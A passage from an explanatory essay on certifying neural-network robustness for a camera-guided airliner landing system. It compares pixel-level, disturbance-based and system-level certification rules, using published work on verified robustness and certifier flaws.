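In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend guarantees that hold only for image changes up to a set size. They respond to critics such as Gilmer and colleagues, who consider this limit too weak, because real attackers need not respect it, and too strict, because it assumes an attacker who can control every pixel.

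Supporters of requiring worst-case robustness mainly argue that it is a minimum standard. A network that changes its answer after a tiny, meaningless perturbation must be relying on something meaningless, even if no attacker ever exploits it. They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", whereas a verifier can work with a distance between images. Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, because an attacker might fool both.

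Defenders of worst-case verification add that the same mathematics can cover other changes. To allow for rotation, for example, a verifier can limit the angle instead of the pixels. This is a good defense of the method, but by making it they concede much of the complaint about its use in aviation. Once the limit applies to roll or haze, the requirement describes a physical disturbance, and someone has to justify its range from flight conditions.

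Their most useful result for certification concerns the missing attack rate. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves that no change up to $\epsilon$ alters the label. Under their assumptions,

$$\text{accuracy under any attack within } \epsilon \;\ge\; \text{VRA}$$

This sets an upper limit on the success probability $s$ without requiring a guess about the attacker's skill. If 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen images pass, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true VRA above 76% with 95% confidence, so an attacker who stays within $\epsilon$ can cause errors on at most 24% of images. That is a guarantee, but 24% is far above one in 10 million, and the number of attempts is still unknown.

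The result also needs changes before it applies to landing. It covers classifiers and assumes that images with different correct labels are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, but position varies continuously. At 3,000 meters, with the 3,000-pixel focal length used earlier, moving the camera half a meter sideways shifts the runway by half a pixel, so two almost identical images have different correct positions. A guarantee for landing would have to allow a stated position error.

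Mangal and colleagues have little hope for verifying networks after training. They cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per image to settle as many as 80% of cases on a small network. They prefer to include the certifier in training, which can produce networks that are fast to check, perhaps even in flight. They respond to concerns about lost accuracy by noting that an accurate and robust classifier exists in theory whenever the classes are far enough apart. Training may not find such a classifier for runway images.

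They also expect certification to end the cycle in which attackers break each new defense. A later paper, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), gives a reason for caution by describing flaws in a certifier that Leino had helped develop. Certifiers of this type estimate $K$, the most that the winning label's lead can shrink per unit of change in the image, and pass the image if the lead is larger than $K\epsilon$. A bug could make the software calculate a $K$ that was far too small.

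The researchers explain how someone could exploit the bug by publishing a misleading model. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 test images that the certifier had declared robust, although that number isn't an error rate for honestly developed models. Because certifiers can fail this way, a regulator who accepts proofs as evidence must also examine the software that produces them, including its rounding errors, which were another of the flaws.

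### Three rules for one landing system

Consider an airliner that uses the camera in the earlier examples to approach a 45-meter-wide runway. It has a runway detector, a corner network and a PnP solver, along with a satellite receiver, inertial instruments and an altimeter. A regulator could write any of these rules:

- **Pixel rule:** no change of up to one brightness level per pixel may shift the estimated position sideways by more than 5 meters.
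- **Disturbance rule:** the estimate must stay within the same 5 meters in the worst combination of listed conditions, such as roll, haze, sun angle, blur and worn markings.
- **System rule:** whatever the network outputs, the aircraft must stay within its alert limit or warn the crew in time for a safe go-around.

#### The pixel rule

The applicant would supply a proof for every image in a random sample, along with evidence that the verifier is correct. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 100,000 fails takes about 300,000 proofs with no failures. At 66 seconds each, the time the combined keypoint method needed for small images and simple brightness changes, this would take 229 days on one computer, though several computers could share the work. The larger obstacle is that the published guarantee for a corner-finding network covers noise about 400,000 times smaller than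 this rule allows.

An applicant might be tempted to shrink the camera images because small ones are easier to verify. This would make the test easier to pass, but the aircraft would locate the runway less accurately.

A system that met a worst-case robustness requirement could still fail in haze or follow a false threshold line. The requirement would protect against slight tampering with the camera feed, but an attacker with that access could make larger changes.

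#### The disturbance rule

Here the applicant would justify the range of each condition from weather records, airport surveys and camera measurements, then search for the worst combination. The rule should require more than one search method, because a gradient attack alone can miss failures, as it did in the roll and contrast tests. The applicant would also need to check the simulator against real flights.

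Covering all the operating conditions is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggestion to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check the data and the network's stability in each. Six conditions with ten steps each give a million boxes. Testing one image per box at a tenth of a second each would take a computer 28 hours. Ten conditions give 10 billion boxes, which would take 32 years. Tests can also miss failures that occur between the tested points. For example, testing sun angles in steps of 30 degrees could miss the glare problem that researchers found between 14 and 23 degrees.

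The rule covers only what is on its list. A regulator could add physical attacks, for example by listing any flat marking up to a certain size near the runway threshold. The applicant would then have to optimize such markings to mislead the model and test them over the complete approach.

#### The system rule

Under this rule, the applicant would assume that the network can output anything and show that the rest of the system limits the harm. If the aircraft's main wheels span 9 meters, a centered landing leaves 18 meters between the wheels and each edge of the runway. The satellite check in the previous section rejects camera positions that differ from the satellite position by more than 6.2 meters. If the satellite position is off by 3 meters in the same direction, the camera position can be off by up to 9.2 meters without triggering an alarm. The wheels would still be almost 9 meters from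 the edge, though wind and steering errors would use up part of that margin.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies equally to a patch, haze or a tampered image. The evidence would include tests that insert false positions into the system, especially slowly drifting ones, and an analysis of how often the check raises false alarms. The applicant would also have to show that the instruments are independent. EASA already asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

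The calculation fails if an attacker jams or spoofs the satellite signal. The rule also lets an attacker force repeated go-arounds, because a system can stay safe by rejecting every false position and still be unable to land. It also raises the FAA's general question of why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. One answer is that a check can be accurate enough to reject a dangerous position without being precise enough, or available often enough, to guide the landing.

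The rules differ most clearly on particular cases:

| Case | Pixel rule | Disturbance rule | System rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-level change to every pixel | Covered | Missed unless listed | Dangerous sideways errors caught |
| Ordinary haze | Missed | Covered if the search finds the worst case | Dangerous sideways errors caught |
| False threshold line | Missed | Covered only if listed | Needs a check on distance or height |
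| Jump to a parallel runway | Missed if it takes a larger pixel change | Covered if the test images include parallel runways | Caught by the satellite check |
| False marking while satellites are jammed | Missed | Covered only if the marking is listed | Missed unless another independent aid is available |

For a landing with working satellite guidance, the system rule should be the test of whether the aircraft is safe enough, because only it limits the effect of an unforeseen attack. The disturbance search would still be necessary, since a network that triggers the monitor on every hazy evening is of little use. Pixel tests are easy to run and can show that a new version of a network is more fragile than the old one, but they are a poor criterion for certification.

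This ranking does not hold where no independent instrument can check the network. A camera may be the only sensor able to detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing, and an uncrewed aircraft might taxi by camera alone. In those cases, no other instrument would catch the network's worst error before it affected the aircraft. A regulator would then have to require robustness to the full list of plausible disturbances, including deliberate markings where an attacker could place them, or withhold approval until an applicant can provide evidence of that robustness. EASA has withheld approval for the most dangerous functions by excluding learned components from levels A and B for now.
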